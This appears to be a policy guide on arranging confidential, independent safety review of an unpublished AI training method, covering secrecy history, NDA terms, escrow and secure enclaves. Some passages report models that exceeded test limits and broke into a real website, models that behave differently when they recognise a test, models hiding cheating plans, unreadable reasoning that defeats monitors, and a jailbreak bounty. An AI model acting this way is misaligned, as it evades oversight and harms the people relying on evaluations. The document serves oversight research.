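Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if disclosure might harm national security. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later, the Patent Office told him that he could describe the device's principles only to federal agents, and that violating the order could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not explain the order, say how long it would last or mention any right of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the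 Seattle order in October.

In January 1987, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order, at the Army's request, on a way to prove one's identity with a zero-knowledge proof. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had applied for a US patent on the method. By then, they had described it at universities and conferences in America, Europe and Israel, according to the book *Moths to the Flame*, and Shamir had to write to colleagues telling them to destroy their copies. The government soon withdrew the order. Landau (1988) concluded that the NSA had apparently stepped in to help the inventors, though nobody would confirm it.

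Such orders were rare. In 1986, the Patent Office received about 125,000 applications, sent about 6,000 to the Defense Department and issued roughly 150 orders. The Patent Office also screens provisional applications, so Ruth's company would face a small risk of an order if it filed one before the review. But the system reaches only inventors who apply for patents, so a competitor who posted the same method online would not face that risk.

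### Voluntary review by the NSA

Diffie and Landau (2002) describe how the government first sought the kind of legal control over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy, where information could be "born classified", or secret from the moment of its creation. Congress did not want to pass such a law, so the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, looked for a voluntary arrangement.

In 1980, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The members, none of whom had asked for access to classified information, considered requiring review of every cryptography paper. They rejected the idea, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

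They recommended a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to journals. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the President's science adviser would choose three. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

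Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems. He feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to support government controls.

By 1982, authors had submitted about 46 papers, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA decided that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein does not say what changes the agency requested, but writes that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. This is encouraging, though authors who expected trouble could have chosen not to submit their papers.

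The NSA was less satisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it disliked reviewing manuscripts at the same time as journals, because referees would already have copies. Parallel review protects the author's priority, but it also lets more people see the details of a method before anyone has decided whether it is dangerous.

Funding gave the NSA another form of influence. In 1980, it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of research proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could seriously harm national security, and it suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman objected, fearing that the NSA would classify his work, and the Foundation gave him a grant. The grant required him to show the Foundation any results that might need classification and to wait up to sixty days for a decision. Rivest's university, MIT, objected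 to this wording, although it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Researchers may readily accept early review but still resist a duty to wait. Rivest received his grant in September 1981 after negotiating different terms.

The voluntary scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. In one of its last well-known cases, in 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing new encryption methods. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, though Merkle himself might have resisted. Someone who had received a copy for review then passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

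The NSA's judgement of danger was also imperfect. It had approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, because his proposal was too general to reveal the threat. Inman later said that demand for encryption had grown much more slowly than he expected, so intelligence gathering suffered less than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how soon the new systems could protect companies' information. While he was asking academics to trust the agency, he publicly denied that it had tampered with a national encryption standard. Declassified documents show that it had pressed IBM for a shorter, weaker key.

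Inventors have biases too. Hellman later regretted how he had argued with the NSA, because he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. Any researcher with a breakthrough is "an interested party," according to Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy.

The cryptography scheme would be difficult to copy for AI. Wallerstein points out that the field had only a few dozen researchers, a technically expert agency and very few troublesome papers. NeurIPS alone received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. However, a single inventor can still copy the scheme's better features: a voluntary submission, a fast reply with reasons, and an appeal to people whom the reviewer did not choose. (Gregory Breit's wartime committee on fission papers had more success in stopping publication, but it controlled access to the journals.)

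### Ruth's choice

Ruth should ask the following questions about each candidate:

1. **Does it accept training methods, or only models?**
2. **Would it gain from using the method?** She should ask about employers, investors, consulting work and planned job moves.
3. **Can it recognise the danger?** She can test this without revealing anything. OpenAI reported in 2025 that punishing a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to hide those plans. A candidate who knows how that happens, and can suggest how to detect it, is probably competent to judge a method that makes written working harder to read.
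4. **What can it forbid, and who would hear an appeal?**
5. **Whom must it tell?** A reviewer may have duties to a government, a funder or an employer that override a promise to Ruth.

The second question rules out a rival laboratory. A conference ethics process comes too late, because too many people would have seen the method by then. Her employer's managers should look at the method first, since they have to approve the review anyway, but they cannot give an impartial opinion on something that would make their models ten times cheaper.

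A government institute might suit Ruth better if the danger depended on classified information, such as whether the method would help people build weapons. But her concern is whether anybody can supervise the resulting models, and independent experts can judge that. She also cannot know what other agencies would do with the method, and the institute may not be able to promise her anything about that.

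A non-profit evaluator is the best candidate for most of the work. If it accepts only models, Ruth can send it one trained with the method and a comparable one trained without it. To review the recipe, she could add a single academic who studies models' written reasoning and has no ties to a competing laboratory. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. If each of two reviewers had an independent 3 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 percent.

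Ruth should approach one candidate at a time, and her first message should not describe the method or say that it makes training cheaper. She could ask whether the organisation reviews unpublished training techniques, how long a review usually takes and what confidentiality terms it would accept. An organisation that refused would then have learned little, particularly if the company's lawyer sent the message.

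## What a confidentiality agreement should say

Ruth's company and the reviewers need to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before anyone outside the company sees the method. Most NDAs exist only to protect the owner of a secret, but one for a safety review must also leave the reviewers free to report bad news, because outsiders cannot rely on a verdict that the company could have suppressed.

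No NDA for reviewing an unpublished training method seems to be public. The closest examples cover unreleased models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, and several evaluators have since described their own terms.

### What the reviewer may see, use and keep

An inventor wants the agreement to cover everything, including the fact that a review is taking place, but a reviewer wants a short list of what is confidential, because a vague promise could later stop her from discussing things she already knew. OpenAI's broad definition of confidential information covers anything a tester learns about the company's technology or research while doing the work, everything the tester produces, and the terms of the contract itself. It excludes information that is already public, that the tester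 can show she already had, or that somebody else lawfully gave her.

Ruth's company could write an agreement that lists the confidential documents by title and also covers anything its staff say about them. It need not require written confirmation after each meeting, the step that Convolve missed. The reviewers could write down their own related ideas before they see the method and publish a hash of the list, as Ruth did with her description. If one of them later published something similar, the list would help show where the idea came from.

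OpenAI's testers may use its confidential information only for their work for OpenAI. Ruth's company would want the same rule, but reviewers will want to apply general lessons from one review to the next. Some technology companies ask for a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they remember without notes. That would be bad for Ruth, since the main idea of a training method may fit in one sentence. She could instead let the reviewers reuse their tests and anything they learn about evaluating models, but nothing that would help somebody train one. They should also agree not to put the training method into an AI tool unless the company has approved the tool's data terms.

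The inventor would like a single named reader, but the reviewer may need to consult colleagues. In February 2026, METR described how it handles this problem when developers give it access to unreleased models. It sorts information into six levels, ranging from public information to information that only a few people at METR may see. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone present knows which company it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

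METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and warns staff about easy mistakes. For example, calendar entries can appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Even truthfully denying access to one company's model is risky, because it helps people narrow down whose model METR does have. METR gave no figures for how often slips happen, so it is hard to judge how well the system works. But the system would suit a method as well as a model, and Ruth's reviewers could copy the codename and the restricted list of readers with almost no effort.

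The company may also want a say in who those readers are. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, sends to work inside the company. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A company could use this power to keep out critics, so Ruth's employer should have to give a written reason for each rejection. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of a team, on the company's premises and under a stricter NDA. In Ruth's case, the academic could read the recipe while the evaluator's staff saw only the models.

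Reviewers also need to talk to the company's staff. NPR reports that under OpenAI's programme for embedded assessors, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees are important because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Ruth's company is small enough to let the reviewers question anyone who worked on the method.

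Deciding how long reviewers should keep the material is harder. The inventor wants it deleted immediately, but the reviewers may need it to defend their verdict. Thieves target even careful reviewers. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March, and in May had tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near-misses. The reviewers could therefore delete the recipe soon after the verdict and keep their test results, their reasoning and a log of who opened which file. If they needed the recipe again, the company could supply it and use the hash to prove it was the same document.

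The company should make a similar promise about the reviewers' tests, because it could otherwise train a model to pass them. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission.

Reviewers who run a model also have to contain it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had reached the internet and exceeded their limits during tests by two outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not clearly told them how they could use it. Irregular, a security company, had left a connection open by mistake, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The UK institute detected the problem on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees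 the scope of outside tests, model isolation and incident reporting, but did not announce stricter confidentiality terms. Ruth's agreement should set a deadline for reporting incidents, and one day would be reasonable.

### Competing work and proof of a breach

Ruth would like the reviewers to stay out of her area for years. The academic cannot accept that, because his work on models' written reasoning is what made him a suitable reviewer. A court might not enforce a long ban either. California, for example, voids most agreements that stop people from practising their profession. Both sides would probably accept a narrower restriction, under which he would not work on making reasoning models cheaper to train for a few months after the review, but could continue any project he had listed before signing.

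He should also tell Ruth if he plans to join an AI company. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit organisations in either direction. OpenAI included cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts in its November 2026 rules for embedded assessors.

A ban on competing work is useful mainly because misuse is so difficult to prove. If a rival published Ruth's method during the review, the reviewer might have leaked it, or the rival might have had the same idea. Suppose, as before, that q is the chance of a leak that leads to a rival's publication, and that rivals finish independently at a rate of r per month. If a rival publishes within t months, the probability that there was a leak is:

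P = q / [1 − (1 − q) × exp(−rt)]

With a 3 percent chance of a leak and r at 0.05, a rival's publication during a two-month review would imply only a 25 percent chance that a leak had occurred. If Ruth knew only that a rival had published within a year, the chance would be about 6 percent. In a civil case, her company would normally have to show that a breach was more likely than not, so the timing alone would not be enough. Timing is stronger evidence in a field with fewer competitors. With r at 0.01, publication during the two-month review would imply a 61 percent chance of a leak.

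The company would need other evidence, such as a rival's paper that used the same arbitrary settings or repeated the same mistake. Ruth could give each reader a copy with slightly different wording or examples in advance, so that a leaked passage would show whose copy it came from. But a competent thief would take only the idea and rewrite everything else.

A contract can shift some of the burden of proof. OpenAI's contract excerpts exempt ideas that the recipient developed independently, but only if the recipient can document this and the people who did the work had no access to OpenAI's secrets. A large organisation can meet the second condition by keeping two teams apart, but an academic who works alone can't, because he has read the secrets himself. He would have to rely on his dated list of earlier ideas.

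The agreement would help only against the reviewer, because a rival that never signed it owes Ruth's company nothing under it. To win against the rival under trade secret law, the company would generally have to show that the rival knew, or should have known, that the information came from a breach. The reviewer may also have too little money to cover the loss. The agreement is therefore most useful for settling in advance what honest people may do, and Ruth will still have to rely on the reviewer's honesty.

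### Credit and payment

Ruth wants sole credit for the method, while the reviewer wants credit for the review and perhaps any suggested improvements. Under US patent law, a reviewer who contributes an essential idea could become a joint inventor, with a joint owner's right to use the patent. OpenAI's contracts say that OpenAI may own what its testers produce and license it back to them for non-commercial research. Ruth should not need terms that broad. The reviewer can keep the tests and the written review, and Ruth's company can keep the method. They can record each suggested improvement when the reviewer makes it, and agree that the reviewer will assign any rights in it to the company in return for a named acknowledgement.

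The company can pay for the reviewer's time, as long as the fee does not depend on the verdict. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on what they find. Some decline it, and Transluce is taking money only to cover computing, equipment and workspace for its OpenAI pilot.

Some AI companies require an NDA for their most sensitive bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about dangerous biology. Participants had to apply and sign an NDA that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. For ordinary software flaws, OpenAI asks people not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and promises to keep their reports confidential.

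Studies of conventional software security reach different conclusions about how strongly money motivates bug hunters. Akgul, Eghtesad, Elazari and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 159 bug hunters to rate what they valued. Rewards and the chance to learn ranked highest, and reputation was among the least important motives. But Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, a study of data from the bounty platform HackerOne, estimated that doubling the reward would produce only about 7 to 15 percent more valid reports. In a 2016 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, only 15 percent of security researchers expected payment for reporting a flaw, while 60 percent said that fear of legal action might keep them from working with the software's maker.

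These results may be compatible. People who already hunt for bounties care about money, but a bigger bounty may mostly draw them away from other programmes or add little to what they would have done anyway. The wider group in the government survey included people who would report flaws without payment if they felt safe. None of these studies covers inventors who submit their own methods. Ruth is risking her own discovery rather than reporting a flaw in somebody else's product, so recognition probably matters much more to her than to a bug hunter. Legal safety may matter to both. Akgul and colleagues found that poor communication, including slow replies and disputes, was the biggest problem for bug hunters, which suggests that the agreement should also specify when Ruth can expect an answer.

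### Who controls the verdict

An inventor would like to approve anything the reviewer publishes, and the reviewer would like to publish without asking. Companies have settled this in different ways. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared their rules in November 2025, partly from their answers to a survey:

| Company | When outside evaluators could publish |
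|---|---|
| Z.ai | Without approval, once the company had released the model |
| OpenAI | Without approval for independent tests of a released model; with approval for tests before release |
| Anthropic, xAI | After the company's review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind | No right listed; the company wrote up the results itself |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No terms listed |

The least restrictive terms applied only after release. Such terms are of limited use for a method, because anybody can examine a method once its inventor has published it. Ruth's reviewers would work under an NDA, like OpenAI's pre-release testers, who needed written approval to publish.

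METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside companies could escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

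METR acknowledged several weaknesses in this arrangement. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its need for good relations with the companies also influenced its decisions, including how hard to resist redactions.

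METR's work with Anthropic shows that reviewers cannot tell from the formal terms how much a company will hold back. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. In November, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that study, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main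 conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The difference probably reflects what METR had seen. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report for the earlier review, but drew on extensive private data for the later one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company cannot share publicly. Ruth's recipe is training information, so her company would want to redact most of the evidence behind a verdict on it. The agreement should therefore protect the conclusion separately from the evidence.

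OpenAI's newer agreements do some of this. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

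Somebody also has to settle disagreements about redactions. Transluce can take them to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee is independent of management, but it still belongs to the organisation under review. Ruth's company has no such committee. A lawyer or retired researcher whom both sides trust could decide instead, but then another person would know the secret. A simpler check would be to let the reviewer see the company's proposed redactions and comment on them publicly. METR did this in an earlier review, after seeing both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report.

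The inventor will also want time to fix any problem before the verdict comes out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include such a period. The reviewer needs a limit on this period, because a company could otherwise delay the verdict indefinitely by promising a fix.

### Do NDAs silence bad news?

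A fair objection to an NDA is that it gives the party under review a way to silence its reviewer. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, studied the thyroid drug Synthroid under a contract that forbade her to publish without the manufacturer's written consent. By the end of 1990, she had found that cheaper versions were equivalent. The manufacturer, Boots, attacked the study and threatened legal action, and in January 1995 Dong withdrew her paper from the medical journal *JAMA* shortly before publication. It came out in April 1997.

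*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects more broadly that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. This applies to Ruth's method too, because experts might well disagree about how readable a model's reasoning needs to be.

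Evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements have published unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. These cases show that reviewers can publish criticism under an NDA, but not how often an NDA prevents it, because the public would not hear about a suppressed review.

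Ruth's company would not hand over the recipe for her method without an NDA, so the realistic alternative to a confidential review is usually no review. This is a good reason to keep the recipe secret, but not to let the company veto the verdict. Ruth's reviewers have more freedom than METR in one respect, because they don't need her company's cooperation for their future work. Their main weakness is a lack of money. A threat of legal action could frighten a small non-profit even if the contract allowed it to publish, so the company should promise not to sue over a verdict reached through the agreed procedure.

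### Warnings to the authorities and the end date

Some dangers are too urgent for the ordinary timetable. The inventor wants any exception to be narrow, because each additional reader could leak the method, while the reviewer wants to be able to warn the government without risking a lawsuit. When OpenAI finds a flaw in somebody else's software, its policy allows it to inform government cybersecurity bodies without the owner's consent. The published excerpts from its contracts with testers give them no similar freedom, and let them inform an authority only when a law or court requires it. (Other parts of the contracts may be more generous.)

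A reasonable exception would let the reviewers warn a named agency, in confidence, if they believed the method could contribute to many deaths or a comparable disaster. They would tell the company first unless the delay was dangerous, and would leave out of the warning any technical detail the agency did not need. The company also has a reason to mention in the agreement that US law gives immunity for confidential reports of suspected crimes. If an agreement with an employee or individual contractor omits this, the company cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal trade secrets law.

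This exception might not cover Ruth's own worry, because a model with unreadable reasoning is not an immediate disaster. The danger would grow gradually as more companies adopted the method. So the reviewers also need the right to publish an unfavourable verdict if her company goes ahead anyway.

OpenAI's contract excerpts end the duty of secrecy two years after disclosure for most information, but keep it in place for trade secrets as long as they remain secret. These terms would suit both the inventor, who would like the duty to last forever, and the reviewer, who would like to know when it ends. If the duty to protect the recipe expired, a court might decide that the company had stopped taking reasonable steps to protect it. The reviewers lose little by keeping a recipe secret, provided that they can talk about their own tests and conclusions.

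### Draft terms for Ruth's review

Ruth could take these terms to her company's lawyer, who would need to adapt them to local law:

1. **Confidential material.** This means the documents on the attached list and anything the company's staff say about them. The review itself stays secret until the company publishes the method or deploys a model trained with it.
2. **Use.** The reviewers may use the material only to judge whether the method could cause serious harm. They may not train models with it for any other purpose or enter it into an AI tool that the company has not approved.
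3. **Competing work.** For six months after the verdict, the academic will not work on reducing the cost of training reasoning models, except on projects that he listed before signing.
4. **People.** Three named members of the evaluator's staff may test the models. Only the academic may read the recipe. The reviewers may question anyone who worked on the method.
5. **Storage and incidents.** The reviewers will report any suspected leak or loss of control over a model within 24 hours. They will delete the recipe and models 30 days after the verdict and keep their results and access log. The company will not keep or train on their tests.
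6. **Credit and fee.** Ruth remains the inventor, and the reviewers own their tests and review. They assign any improvements to the company, which will acknowledge them by name. It pays half the fee at the start and half on delivery, whatever the verdict.
7. **Verdict.** The reviewers will deliver it within eight weeks. The company then has 14 days to point out factual errors and up to 60 more to fix any problem. After that, the reviewers may publish their conclusion if the company has published the method or deployed a model trained with it, even if only inside the company.
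8. **Redactions.** The company may remove details that would help somebody reproduce the method, but not the conclusion. A neutral person named in the agreement settles any dispute within five working days. The reviewers may say that the company made redactions and whether their conclusion depends on the missing evidence.
9. **Serious danger.** The reviewers may warn the named government agency in confidence if they reasonably believe that the method could contribute to mass casualties or comparable harm. They will give the company 48 hours' notice unless waiting would increase the danger.
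10. **End date.** The duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for the recipe, which the reviewers must protect for as long as it remains a trade secret. The end date does not limit the rights in terms 7 and 9.

The company will probably resist the seventh term most, because it lets outsiders criticise a product already on sale. But if the company shelves the method, the reviewers publish nothing about it for two years, and even then they cannot reveal the recipe. Ruth could point out that the company would control whether the term took effect, since it could read the verdict before deciding whether to use the method.

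## Escrow and secure computing: testing a method without handing it over

Under a confidentiality agreement, Ruth's company can penalize a reviewer for leaking her method, but he will still know the method after the review. The company could rely less on his honesty by limiting what he sees, where he sees it and what he can take away. Some of the tools for this are decades old. Others depend on special computer chips, and so far people have used these tools to test finished models, not methods.

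### Escrow

In escrow, an owner deposits material with a third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. For example, a bank that depends on a small supplier's software may insist that the supplier deposit the source code with a specialist escrow company, which gives the bank the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. A basic deposit typically costs several hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, plus fees for checking or releasing the files. A law firm can also hold a deposit.

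For the basic fee, the escrow company usually checks little more than whether the files have arrived and will open. For more money, it may try to build the program from them, and deposits often turn out to lack something essential. Even when a deposit is complete, nobody has checked whether its contents are dangerous.

The usual release conditions would be wrong for a dangerous method, because releasing the recipe to customers if Ruth's company went bankrupt would spread it. The agreement should instead require the escrow company to destroy the deposit or pass it to a named government agency. It also needs a trigger that the escrow company can check without expertise, such as a signed instruction from the neutral person who settles disputes under the confidentiality agreement. A condition like "if the method proves dangerous" would take expertise to judge.

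Escrow is more useful as a supplement to a review. After the reviewers delete their copy, the deposit preserves the exact version they judged, even if the company loses its own copy or refuses to produce it. A second reviewer could examine that version if somebody disputed the verdict. The company could encrypt the deposit and leave the key with its lawyer, so that a thief would have to steal both the deposit and the key to read the method. There seem to be no public examples of a laboratory depositing an unpublished training method for this purpose.

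### What a reviewer has to see

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", which arises when a developer and an evaluator each need information that the other wants to hide. The developer wants to hide how it trained a model, but the evaluator may need to know this to explain what the model does. The evaluator wants to hide its test questions so that the developer can't make the model behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's cars, for example, recognised official emissions tests from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how their emissions controls worked.

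How much Ruth's company must reveal depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access shows all the model's internal activity and gives the evaluator much more freedom to alter it.

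Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with the information and time an evaluator receives:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as topics in the training data | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

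The time limits are demanding by current standards. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. But the levels describe access to models. Even AL3 mainly covers the data a company used and doesn't require the company to explain its training procedure, so an evaluator with the highest level of access could still know nothing about Ruth's recipe.

Black-box tests have become less reliable as models have learned to recognise them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages where OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it was being tested. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. Adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in its Mythos Preview model 6.5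 percent of the time, and stated awareness 0.8 percent of the time. Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to read a model's internal activity, and to suppress its awareness of tests where the developer can do so. Apollo would itself benefit from this access, but the experiments support its case.

The argument applies even more strongly to Ruth's method. If her models write in fragments nobody can follow, evaluators lose the easiest way to notice that a model has recognised a test.

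But deeper access helps more with some questions than with others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped most in estimating whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in detecting a developer that secretly returned the model's answer to a different question. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance there.

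Their third task was to detect lies told by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no view of the model's internals. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 examples and a view of the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and that layer. Deeper layers added little, except in one model. This is encouraging for Ruth, because her company could probably reveal one layer's activity without revealing how it trained the model.

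But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made it worse. A new training method might produce new kinds of deception that a detector built on older models could miss. None of the three tasks involved judging a training method.

### Questions that need the method itself

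Ruth's main worry is about behaviour, so the evaluators could investigate much of it by comparing one model trained with her method and one trained without it. Other questions need more:

| Question | What the reviewers need |
|---|---|
| Can people or monitoring software follow this model's written working? | The model's answers and working |
| Does this model hide things that its words do not reveal? | Its internal activity as well |
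| Does the problem appear in larger models or after longer training? | To have the method run with settings they choose |
| Why does the problem arise, and would a small change prevent it? | To read the recipe and test changes to it |
| How easily could a competitor discover the method or put it to worse use? | To read the recipe |

The third question is easy to overlook. An evaluator can learn a great deal about one model by putting a million questions to it, but that model is only one product of the method. Suppose the company trains five models with different settings and the evaluators find no problem in any of them. If 45 percent of such training runs produced a bad model, there would still be a 5 percent chance of getting five good ones in a row. Five clean results therefore cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence that nearly half of training runs go wrong. Twenty clean results would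 lower that limit to about 14 percent. Both limits assume that the settings are typical of those other people would use, so the evaluators should choose them.

Reviewers do not need to read the recipe for this. They could send the company a list of model sizes, training lengths and random starting points, and receive the finished models. They would have to trust that the company had used the method and had not replaced the worst models.

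### Inspection on the company's premises

The simplest way to let someone read a recipe without giving them a copy is to have them read it in the owner's office. Ruth's company could put the academic in a room with an offline computer, take his phone at the door and check his notes before he leaves. Charnock and colleagues list similar measures from other industries, including escorts, accounts that expire automatically and logs of the files a visitor opened.

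These measures address most of the dangers that worry AI companies. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the evaluation. They argue that developers restrict access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A reading room prevents nearly all copying of files, but a visitor can still remember the main idea.

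An owner that hosts a review can also restrict what the reviewers investigate and report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Ruth's company should let the academic add questions as he reads, since he cannot know beforehand what he will need to ask about the recipe.

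Inspectors also need to know that what they are shown is what the company actually uses. In 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff could examine its source code. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could not be confident that this was the code running in British networks. Ruth's reviewers would have the same problem if the company showed the academic one recipe and trained the evaluators' models with another. The academic could reduce this risk by watching the company start a small training run from the files he had read, then comparing the result with the models the evaluators had received.

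### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program on data that the machine's operator cannot read. It could let reviewers test Ruth's method on a rented computer without the company handing over the recipe, and without the company seeing their tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing statements. It also publishes certificates that let anybody check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
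2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, and signs it. This signed statement of which program is running is called remote attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to. It also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
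5. Only then do the two sides send in their secrets. The program runs and releases the agreed result. When the enclave shuts down, the temporary key disappears.

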